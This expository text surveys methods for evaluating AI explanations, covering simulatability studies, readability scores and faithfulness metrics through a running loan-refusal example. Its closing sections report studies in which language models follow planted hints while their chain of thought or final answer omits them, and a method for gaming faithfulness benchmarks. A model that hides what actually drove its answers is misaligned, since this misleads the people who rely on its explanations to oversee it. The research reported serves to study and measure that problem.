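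Plausibility (how reasonable an explanation seems) is easily confused with comprehensibility because researchers sometimes define one in terms of the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes plausibility as whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable to people. Pinto and Paquette treat plausibility as a prerequisite for being understood, and call it nonsensical to explain that a model labelled a student disengaged because the student did well on a problem. But a teacher can understand that explanation and use it to predict how the model will label the next student who does well. Pinto and Paquette also point out that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model. A reader has to understand the explanation to use that evidence. Conversely, a letter telling Ana that her overall profile did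 not meet the lender's criteria sounds reasonable, but she can't conclude anything from it.

Readers can also feel they have understood an explanation when they have not. The letter that led Ana to negotiate a useless raise seemed perfectly clear to her. Satisfaction questionnaires record whether readers feel they have understood.

Finally, a simple model can have a difficult explanation. Ana's model fits on one line, but her Shapley values are fractions that few applicants could interpret. Pinto and Paquette argue that even a decision tree or a linear regression needs an explanation to connect its workings to what a user understands. Conversely, a model with billions of numerical weights might refuse everyone who earns less than 3,000 euros, and one sentence would explain those refusals.

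### Testing readers by asking them to predict

Researchers can avoid relying on the reader's feelings by testing what the reader can do. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's outputs after seeing an explanation. In forward simulation, the reader gets the explanation and a new input, such as Ben's application, and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, its output and the explanation, and then predicts the output after a change to the input. (Pinto and Paquette use a variant in which the reader has to pick the change that would alter the output.)

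Either test needs a control condition in which readers make the same predictions without the explanation. Suppose three people see Ana's application and the refusal, and have to predict what the model would do after each of four changes to the application. The first gets no explanation and assumes the refusal will stand whatever changes. The second reads only that Ana's income is below the required 3,000 euros. The third gets the full rule and understands it.

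| Change to Ana's application | Model's decision | Prediction with no explanation | Prediction from the income letter | Prediction from the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income 3,000 | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse |
| income 3,000, debt 10,000 | approve | refuse | approve | approve |
| debt 5,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| income 3,000, five years in job | approve | refuse | approve | approve |
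| **Correct** | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The income letter looks good at 75 per cent, but the control reader got 50 per cent with no letter at all, so the letter deserves credit for only 25 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

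This is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, for the income letter and 1 for the full rule. A negative value means readers would have done better without the explanation.

The result depends heavily on which changes the researchers choose. If they had tested only the first change, the income letter would have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, but with only the other three it would have looked perfect.

Simulatability also depends on faithfulness. If the letter had wrongly given Ana's postcode as the reason, a reader who understood it completely would still have predicted badly. A bad score therefore doesn't show whether the explanation was inaccurate, misunderstood or both. To study comprehensibility by itself, researchers can show people the actual rule or model, so that any errors come from misunderstanding it.

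Scoring people's predictions of an AI's behaviour as right or wrong can hide differences between explanations. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues asked 69 people with no AI background to predict the moves of a program that plays an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. The study compared two designs of the program's explanations over 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the designs on only one move. Measuring how much worse the predicted move was than the program's choice, by the program's own estimate, showed differences on six.

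The newer design listed the program's five best options for its previous move. On three of the six moves, the game continued along the same lines and the list was a good guide. On the other three, the game had just changed direction, and people who had seen the list often picked an outdated move from it. On one move, the newer design had opposite effects on people with different problem-solving styles. An average over all readers and moves would not have shown these differences, though Hamid and colleagues judged many of them by eye and the subgroups were small.

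### New terms cost readers more than extra lines

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote sets of if-then rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each question concerned a different alien. An on-screen dictionary listed, for example, which foods were grains. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

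The table gives the extra time per question, in seconds, for each added piece of complexity, counting only correct answers.

| Added to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| one more newly defined concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| one more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| one more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| one more repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people in both settings. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of length were statistically significant in only one setting, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither.

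Lage and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting a concept. Some rule sets named the concept, defined it on its own line and then used the name. Others spelled it out each time. People were 8 seconds faster with meals and 13 seconds faster with medicines when the rules spelled everything out, although the researchers had expected names to help by making the lines shorter. In Ana's case, the lender could define an "established borrower" as someone who owes at most 10,000 euros or has five years in the job, and then say that it lends to established borrowers who earn 3,000 euros. The experiment suggests that she would work through the explanation faster without the new term. Each name appeared only twice in a set of rules, though, and a term that appears forty times in a long contract may well be worth learning.

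None of these variations clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The analysis covered only 367 of the 900 people recruited, since nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues attributed this mainly to people rushing through for the payment. But some may have been unable to follow the rules, in which case the timings apply only to readers who already could.

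### A clear model and its mistakes

A reader who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's multipliers, and the other half saw a black box. All participants saw the same flats and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

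In the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants guessed each of a model's predictions before seeing it. As expected, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model came closest. The control groups, who saw the model as a black box, had already seen ten flats with its predictions, so the clear presentation helped people guess better than they could from examples alone.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this flat far too high. People who could see the amount added per bathroom corrected the price less than people who saw the model only as a black box. The result held in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

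Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display gave people too much to look at. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output, even though it was still only a sum. The researchers had not originally planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in both of the first two experiments. In another experiment, participants estimated the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings were better at correcting it than in the earlier experiments. When the display pointed out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of showing the model's workings essentially disappeared.

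The two-feature display was therefore comprehensible enough for people to predict the model's output. Spotting a bad prediction also requires examining the flat closely, which a list of coefficients does not encourage.

### Predicting language models from their self-explanations

Researchers now apply the same tests to language models' self-explanations. The reader is usually another language model, which makes thousands of predictions affordable.

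Mayne and colleagues had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explain their answers. Five models acting as readers then predicted the answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models improved the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which closed 11 to 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. For 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly.

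The form of the explanation makes a large difference. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three small models with questions about Wikipedia passages. A reader model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, with and without an explanation of the original answer. Some explanations came from an attribution method that finds the part of the passage that most influenced the answer. The gains are the percentage-point increases in exactly correct predictions when the reader had an explanation, and each range covers the three models.

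| Explanation given to the reader | Gain |
|---|---|
| the model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| the most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| that sentence plus its most influential words, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| the model's justification after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| the most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
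| the most influential words alone, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Both experiments used fairly routine questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake. They then used such experiments to train models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models got better at this, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Training them to explain their behaviour in words gave weaker, mixed results.

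In a separate test, reader models predicted the effects of such edits using three tools that describe a model's internal activity. They did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but left out the connection. When the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions made this explicit in only 0.6 per cent of cases. A rationale that highlights Ana's income, debt and tenure has the same weakness, since she can see what mattered but not how the three combine.

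Readers can't be expected to predict the exact wording of longer outputs. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore had people check whether GPT-4 Turbo's next output contained the items its explanation would lead a reader to expect. News summaries contained 81 to 89 per cent of these items, but medical suggestions contained only 51 to 59 per cent. The study had no control condition, and most readers would expect a news summary to mention the main event even without an explanation, so the explanations probably helped readers less than the higher figures suggest.

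Evidence from human readers is scarcer and less encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but some changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted the model's answer about police officers.

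On the same task, strong reader models gained about 15 points and weak ones about 31. The reader model agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. With so few volunteers, a real benefit of several points could have gone unnoticed, but gains for reader models are still a poor guide to gains for people.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The volunteers' confidence fits a well-known psychological pattern. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil showed that people think they can explain how things work in more depth than they can, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's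 account. Their ratings fell after they tried to write the explanations.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta, so their ratings can't have fallen only because any test makes people more modest. One cause proposed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI, and predicts that the illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get.

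In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read explanations of an AI system. The explanations were feature attributions for single decisions, with numbers that add up to the output, like Ana's, and readers had to build their own picture of the whole model from them. Readers rated their own understanding lower after it was examined.

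This could easily happen to Ana. Her three numbers look complete because they add up exactly and income is clearly the largest. If someone asked her whether the model would approve Ben, she would discover that she did not know where the thresholds were. If she filled in a questionnaire straight after reading the letter, it would record her opinion before she discovered this.

### Whether correct prediction shows understanding

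Critics of prediction tests object that a reader can predict an output without understanding the explanation. Pinto and Paquette raise this objection to their own questionnaire. Their model detects students who "game the system" by exploiting learning software to get answers instead of working them out. Participants see a student's actions as a grid of coloured cells, with features labelled v01 to v24, beside the patterns that the model looks for. They could get full marks by matching the patterns, without knowing what any of the cells stand for.

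Whether that matters depends on the task. If Ana just wants to know what will happen when she applies again, she only needs to be able to predict the decision. A teacher who has to decide whether to speak to a student needs to know what v07 means, and a test of pattern matching would not show whether the teacher knows this.

Readers may also predict correctly from what they already know. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The reader then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This requires knowing what a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation did not mention. A control condition partly solves this problem, because readers in both conditions have the same prior knowledge. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, Mayne and colleagues also kept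 each new case close to the original, and Lage and colleagues used aliens.

A control condition can't separate what an explanation reveals about the model from what it reveals about the subject. Hong and Roth tested for this in their experiment with Wikipedia passages by giving the reader one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to have come from help with the passage, which would be useful for predicting any competent model. Mayne and colleagues compared a model's own explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger, so at least some of the gain was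 specific to the model.

A wrong prediction doesn't prove misunderstanding either. Someone could know how the eight-feature price model works and still be unable to do eight multiplications and add the results in their head. In that case the explanation takes too much effort to use, and a calculator would help more than a clearer description.

### What readability scores leave out

Testing readers takes time and money, so providers and researchers often use automatic scores as a substitute. The best-known formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the length of sentences and words, and a higher score means an easier text:

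score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

"Your income was too low for this loan" scores about 104 on the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which counts as very easy. "Your loan was too low for this income" gets the same score, although it makes no sense as a reason for refusing Ana a loan. "Failed gate one" scores 119, which makes it the easiest of the three by this measure. The formula can flag a letter full of forty-word sentences, but it doesn't account for which terms Ana knows, whether she can tell how the conditions combine, or what she wants to do next.

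Language models can give more sophisticated scores. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used one to rate explanations of image classifications from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including comprehensibility, defined as being readable and accessible to non-experts. Such a model would probably identify "gate one" as jargon. Three researchers checked the ratings by scoring 192 of the cases themselves, and their scores agreed reasonably well with the model's on six of the nine qualities (correlations above 0.6). However, researchers are not the non-experts in the definition, and neither they nor the model had to use the explanations for anything.

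A text can become more readable without becoming more useful. In Hong and Roth's comparison, having a language model rewrite the attribution evidence to make it more fluent helped the reader by only about 2 points, while a stiff template that repeated the key sentence word for word helped by 10 to 17. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. Their reader was a model, which may be less affected by clumsy wording than a person would be, but a person also can't use information that the rewrite leaves out.

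## Faithfulness to the model

A faithful explanation matches what the model does. A letter that gives Ana's postcode as the reason for her refusal would be wrong, even if it were short, clear and easy to act on, because the model never uses the postcode. Researchers have proposed many ways to test whether an explanation is faithful, and these tests can give opposite results even on a model as small as the one in Ana's case.

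### Accurate, convincing and true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing faithfulness with plausibility is dangerous. They describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but inaccurate, the judge may act on reasons the model never used. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

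People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility. They also reject judging faithfulness by whether explanations improve people's decisions. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but would have nothing to do with how the system reached its outputs.

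One explanation method can match human judgment better than another and still be less faithful to the model. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer. On film reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers that set how much a neural network draws on each word. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.42 against 0.28, out of 1). But deleting the words LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.13 for the words attention ranked highest.

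In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation and call pursuing it an ethical issue.

Faithfulness is also separate from truth about the world. Ana might really be a bad risk because her hours vary from month to month and she could miss a payment. But citing her hours would be an unfaithful explanation of the refusal, because the model has no information about them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction for models that answer questions about images, where a sound argument for an answer may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. An explanation needs to be accurate about the model even when the model is wrong, so Jacovi and Goldberg would keep correct answers supplied by people out of faithfulness tests.

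Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", since every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong about some inputs. Suppose the lender told Ana that the model approves everyone who earns at least 3,000 euros and refuses everyone else. If each applicant either passes or fails the tests for income, debt and tenure, there are eight combinations, and this rule gives the right decision for seven. But it wrongly predicts approval for applicants with sufficient income, high debt and short tenure, which is the combination Ana would have after a raise. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring faithfulness separately for different kinds of input, which here would show that the rule fails for applicants like her.

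### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of a small sample of its answers. About 56 per cent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, of whom 23.5 per cent had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

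Two common measures for rationales come from DeYoung and colleagues. Here x is the input, R is the parts of x in the rationale, and s(x) is the model's score for the output it originally gave, such as the probability of a refusal. The score is always for that original output, even if the model would choose a different one after the input is changed.

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

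Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when the model receives only the rationale. A low value is good because it means the rationale was enough to produce the output. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the rationale is removed. Here a high value is good because it means the model depended on the rationale.

DeYoung and colleagues delete words from a text, but Ana's model needs a value for every feature. One can instead replace each removed feature with a high or low value, chosen with equal probability, so that it passes the model's test half the time. The model certainly refuses her actual application, so the score for it is 1.

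For the rationale {income}, we first keep the applicant's income and replace the other features at random. The model still always refuses, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. When we instead replace her income and keep the rest, the model also always refuses, because her debt is too high and her tenure too short. Comprehensiveness is therefore also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score for this application.

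| Rationale for Ana's refusal | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0 | 0 |
| debt, tenure | 0 | 0 |
| income, debt | 0 | 1/4 |
| income, debt, tenure | 0 | 3/8 |
| postcode | 3/8 | 0 |

The rationale {income} scores no higher on comprehensiveness than {postcode}, although Ana's income alone guaranteed the refusal and her postcode had no effect. This happens whenever a model has two separate grounds for the same output, because removing one leaves the other in place. Any set of features that guarantees the output has perfect sufficiency, but a set scores above zero on comprehensiveness only if it includes all the features in one of Ana's counterfactuals from the section on relevance.

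A rationale that marked the whole application would match the best score in both columns, so comparisons need a limit on length. When a method scores words instead of selecting a rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take as many of its top-ranked words as people marked on average in that collection. They also average the results over several lengths, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent.

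The results depend on what replaces the removed features. If the replacements came from a typical refused applicant, the model would refuse Ana whichever features the rationale kept, so even {postcode} would get a perfect sufficiency score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement can change which feature attribution method ranks highest.

### Infidelity

Infidelity applies to feature attributions and tests the numbers themselves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019:

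infidelity = average over I of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

φ is the list of attribution scores, one per feature. I is a change to the input, also with one number per feature, and x − I is the input after the change. The product φ · I multiplies each feature's score by its change and adds up the results, which gives the fall in the model's score that the attribution predicts. The actual fall is s(x) − s(x − I). Infidelity squares the difference between the two and averages it over many changes, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. Lower is better.

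In Ana's case, 1 stands for each of her own values and 0 for the corresponding value of the approved reference applicant in the first section. Her Shapley values for refusal are then 4/6 for income, 1/6 each for debt and tenure, and 0 for the postcode. The signs are reversed because s now measures refusal. If the tester swaps in the reference applicant's values one at a time, the model still refuses her after every swap, so the actual fall is always 0 and infidelity is (16/36 + 1/36 + 1/36 + 0)/4 = 1/8. An attribution that gave every feature a score of 0 would have a perfect infidelity of 0, although it would imply that nothing on her application mattered.

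If the tester swaps all four values at once, the result reverses. The Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 1, so their infidelity is 0, while the row of zeros has an infidelity of 1.

### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses an invented model with four features and an input that scores 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. They compare three attributions. For the two measures that need a rationale, they use each attribution's two highest-scoring features.

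| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure because the features interact. Removing feature 3 causes a drop of 2 points and removing feature 4 a drop of 1, but removing both causes a drop of 19. Infidelity doesn't capture this interaction because the changes used in the proof affect only one feature at a time. Features 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects but together contribute only 1 point without the other two.

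Shanklin and colleagues break each such measure into three parts to explain how the measures differ. The comparisons are the changed inputs that the tester compares with the original. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good result for each comparison. The aggregation rule combines the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows four of these measures.

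| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | inputs after changes drawn from a chosen distribution | the predicted fall in the score should match the actual fall | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | inputs with random groups of features replaced | pairs the actual fall with the group's total attribution | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | the score should fall | average (of one result) |
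| Sufficiency | the input with only the rationale | the score should stay high | average (of one result) |

### What the disagreement means

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single relation between explanation and model, but an incompletely specified one. All these measures test whether an explanation is correct about the model's behaviour, but a rationale or an attribution can be read as making different claims about that behaviour. The rationale {income} could mean that Ana's low income was enough for a refusal, which is true. It could also mean that she would have got the loan if not for her income, which is false. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second, so the rationale's perfect score on sufficiency and its zero on comprehensiveness are both correct.

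On this view, a tester has to choose the claim that matters for a particular use and justify the choice, rather than expect to find one right measure. Shanklin and colleagues try this approach on the notices that US lenders send to applicants they refuse.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, reach a much harsher conclusion, that current measures are not reliable enough for real use. They tested four measures on explanations they considered perfect. Their models were decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about single pixels. The explanation for an image was the pixels the tree had checked, each with a weight. They trained a separate tree on each of two sets of 52,000 artificial images of simple shapes, one set with black backgrounds and the other with textured backgrounds.

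| Measure | Value they expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | about 86 million |

Part of the failure these figures show may come from the expected values. We know for certain which pixels a decision tree checked, but their weights came from the impurity criterion. This measures how well each question separated the training images, which may differ from the pixel's effect on one output. A perfect explanation may also be unable to score 1. Ana's full rationale of income, debt and tenure includes everything that mattered, but its comprehensiveness is only 3/8.

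The difference between the two sets of images is harder to dismiss, because the claim being tested and the procedure for producing explanations were the same for both. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the worse results to altered images that look unlike anything the model saw in training. A black patch blends into a black background but stands out against a textured one, where a model may react to the patch itself.

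Both positions are partly right. Every number in Shanklin and colleagues' proof is exact, so better instruments would not make the three measures agree. But their framework also allows two measures of the same claim to disagree because one of them works badly. Their evidence that all the measures share one standard of accuracy is weaker, because the framework only includes measures that compare the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal steps would reject that standard, and the framework excludes measures that test for this.

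Some researchers test the measures directly. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. This requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the study used random explanations as the less faithful ones. A measure that can distinguish a good explanation from a random one may still not help choose between two good ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. It cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

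Using several measures does not protect against deliberate gaming. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that raises sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores by treating the altered texts used in the tests differently from ordinary ones. On a collection of medical articles, randomly chosen words scored −0.16 and LIME's words 0.01 on a scale that combines both measures, where higher is better. With the algorithm added, the random words scored 0.50, and the model's accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. A provider who controls both the model and the test could make almost any explanation look faithful.

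### Changing the model instead of the input

A more basic test is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Suppose a program explains Ana's refusal by highlighting the largest numbers on her application. If the lender switched to a model that decides only by postcode, the program would still highlight the same numbers. The highlights don't depend on the model, so they can't show how it reached its decision.

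An explanation that stays the same after a drastic change to the model is strong evidence against the method that produced it, but passing this test proves little, since an explanation can change with the model and be wrong every time. After a small change, the explanation may correctly stay the same. For example, if the lender raised its debt limit from 10,000 to 11,000 euros, Ana would still fail all three of its tests. Subhash and colleagues classify tests that change the model as a kind of sensitivity, and note that they can also help protect against people who alter a model to manipulate its explanations.

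Another way to test faithfulness is to compare two models that give the same outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many researchers assume such models must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this assumption in 2019 to test attention weights as explanations, by training models that imitated another model's predictions but had different attention weights.

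Whether this discredits attention depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. The lender could rewrite its rule as two separate checks (income and debt, or income and tenure) without changing any decisions. An explanation of how the model calculates the result should then change, but an explanation of what the model does should stay the same, because it only has to match the decisions to be faithful.

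A third approach, called ROAR, removes the features an explanation ranks as important from the data and trains a new model on what is left. If the features mattered, the new model should perform worse. Retraining avoids the problem of strange inputs, because the new model is trained on the altered data. But it tests a different model from the one that made the decision. A lender that retrained without income might get a model that uses postcode as a substitute and predicts repayment almost as well. The small drop in performance would suggest that income hardly mattered, even though Ana's income was enough by itself to make the original model refuse her.

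### Why language models need different tests

Removing words to test an explanation works less well with large language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that such a model may still classify a review as positive or negative after a tester deletes every word that expresses an opinion, because it can draw on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer when the altered text looks odd. Even a missing comma can change its output, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

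Self-explanations also differ from attributions in that they are written in ordinary prose and can mention anything. The usual test adds something to the prompt, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The tester adds the word "secretly" and asks the model to judge the situation again. The self-explanation passes if it mentions the secrecy and the answer changed, or if it doesn't mention the secrecy and the answer stayed the same. Otherwise, it fails.

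The test needs no theory of what happens inside the model. It can show that an explanation left out one influence, but not that the rest of the explanation is accurate.

A counterfactual self-explanation is easier to check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model edits a text so that its own answer would change, and is then run on the edited text. If the answer changes, the counterfactual is faithful. The study also measures how small the edit is, since rewriting the entire text would usually change the answer but explain very little.

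Another approach changes the explanation but not the question. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model answers a question from the explanation alone. A second prompt asks for the fewest edits that would make the explanation support a different answer, and the model answers again from the edited version. If its answer doesn't change to match the edit, the explanation probably didn't determine it. Sun describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and considers it an open problem to show that they measure faithfulness.

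### Hints that models follow but do not mention

The best-known results come from planting hints in prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models often followed the hint, but their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, gave other reasons and did not mention the hint.

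In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, disclose what influenced their answers. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

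Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Young counted a hint as having influenced the answer if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The table leaves out a hint that only reordered the options.

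| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer is right | 53.9% |
| an answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| the grading software expects this answer | 77.7% |
| someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The average score was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and its score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its result in 2025. Young says the likely reasons include more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the rise is not good evidence that the model became more faithful.

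The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Young also used a looser procedure, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three models. Under this procedure the average rate was 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. Nearly all the chains of thought seem to have mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of them as relying on the professor's opinion. In Shanklin and colleagues' terms, the two procedures used the same comparisons but different assessment rules.

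Most users read only the final answer, so they would often not learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found a reference to it in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but some answers may omit the hint simply because the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a brief reply may give no reasons at all.

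Some chains of thought that left out the hint may still be accurate, because the answer may have changed by chance. Young ran each prompt once, with settings meant to keep the output constant, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that answers can vary even between identical runs. Running each question several times without a hint would show how often the answer changes by chance.

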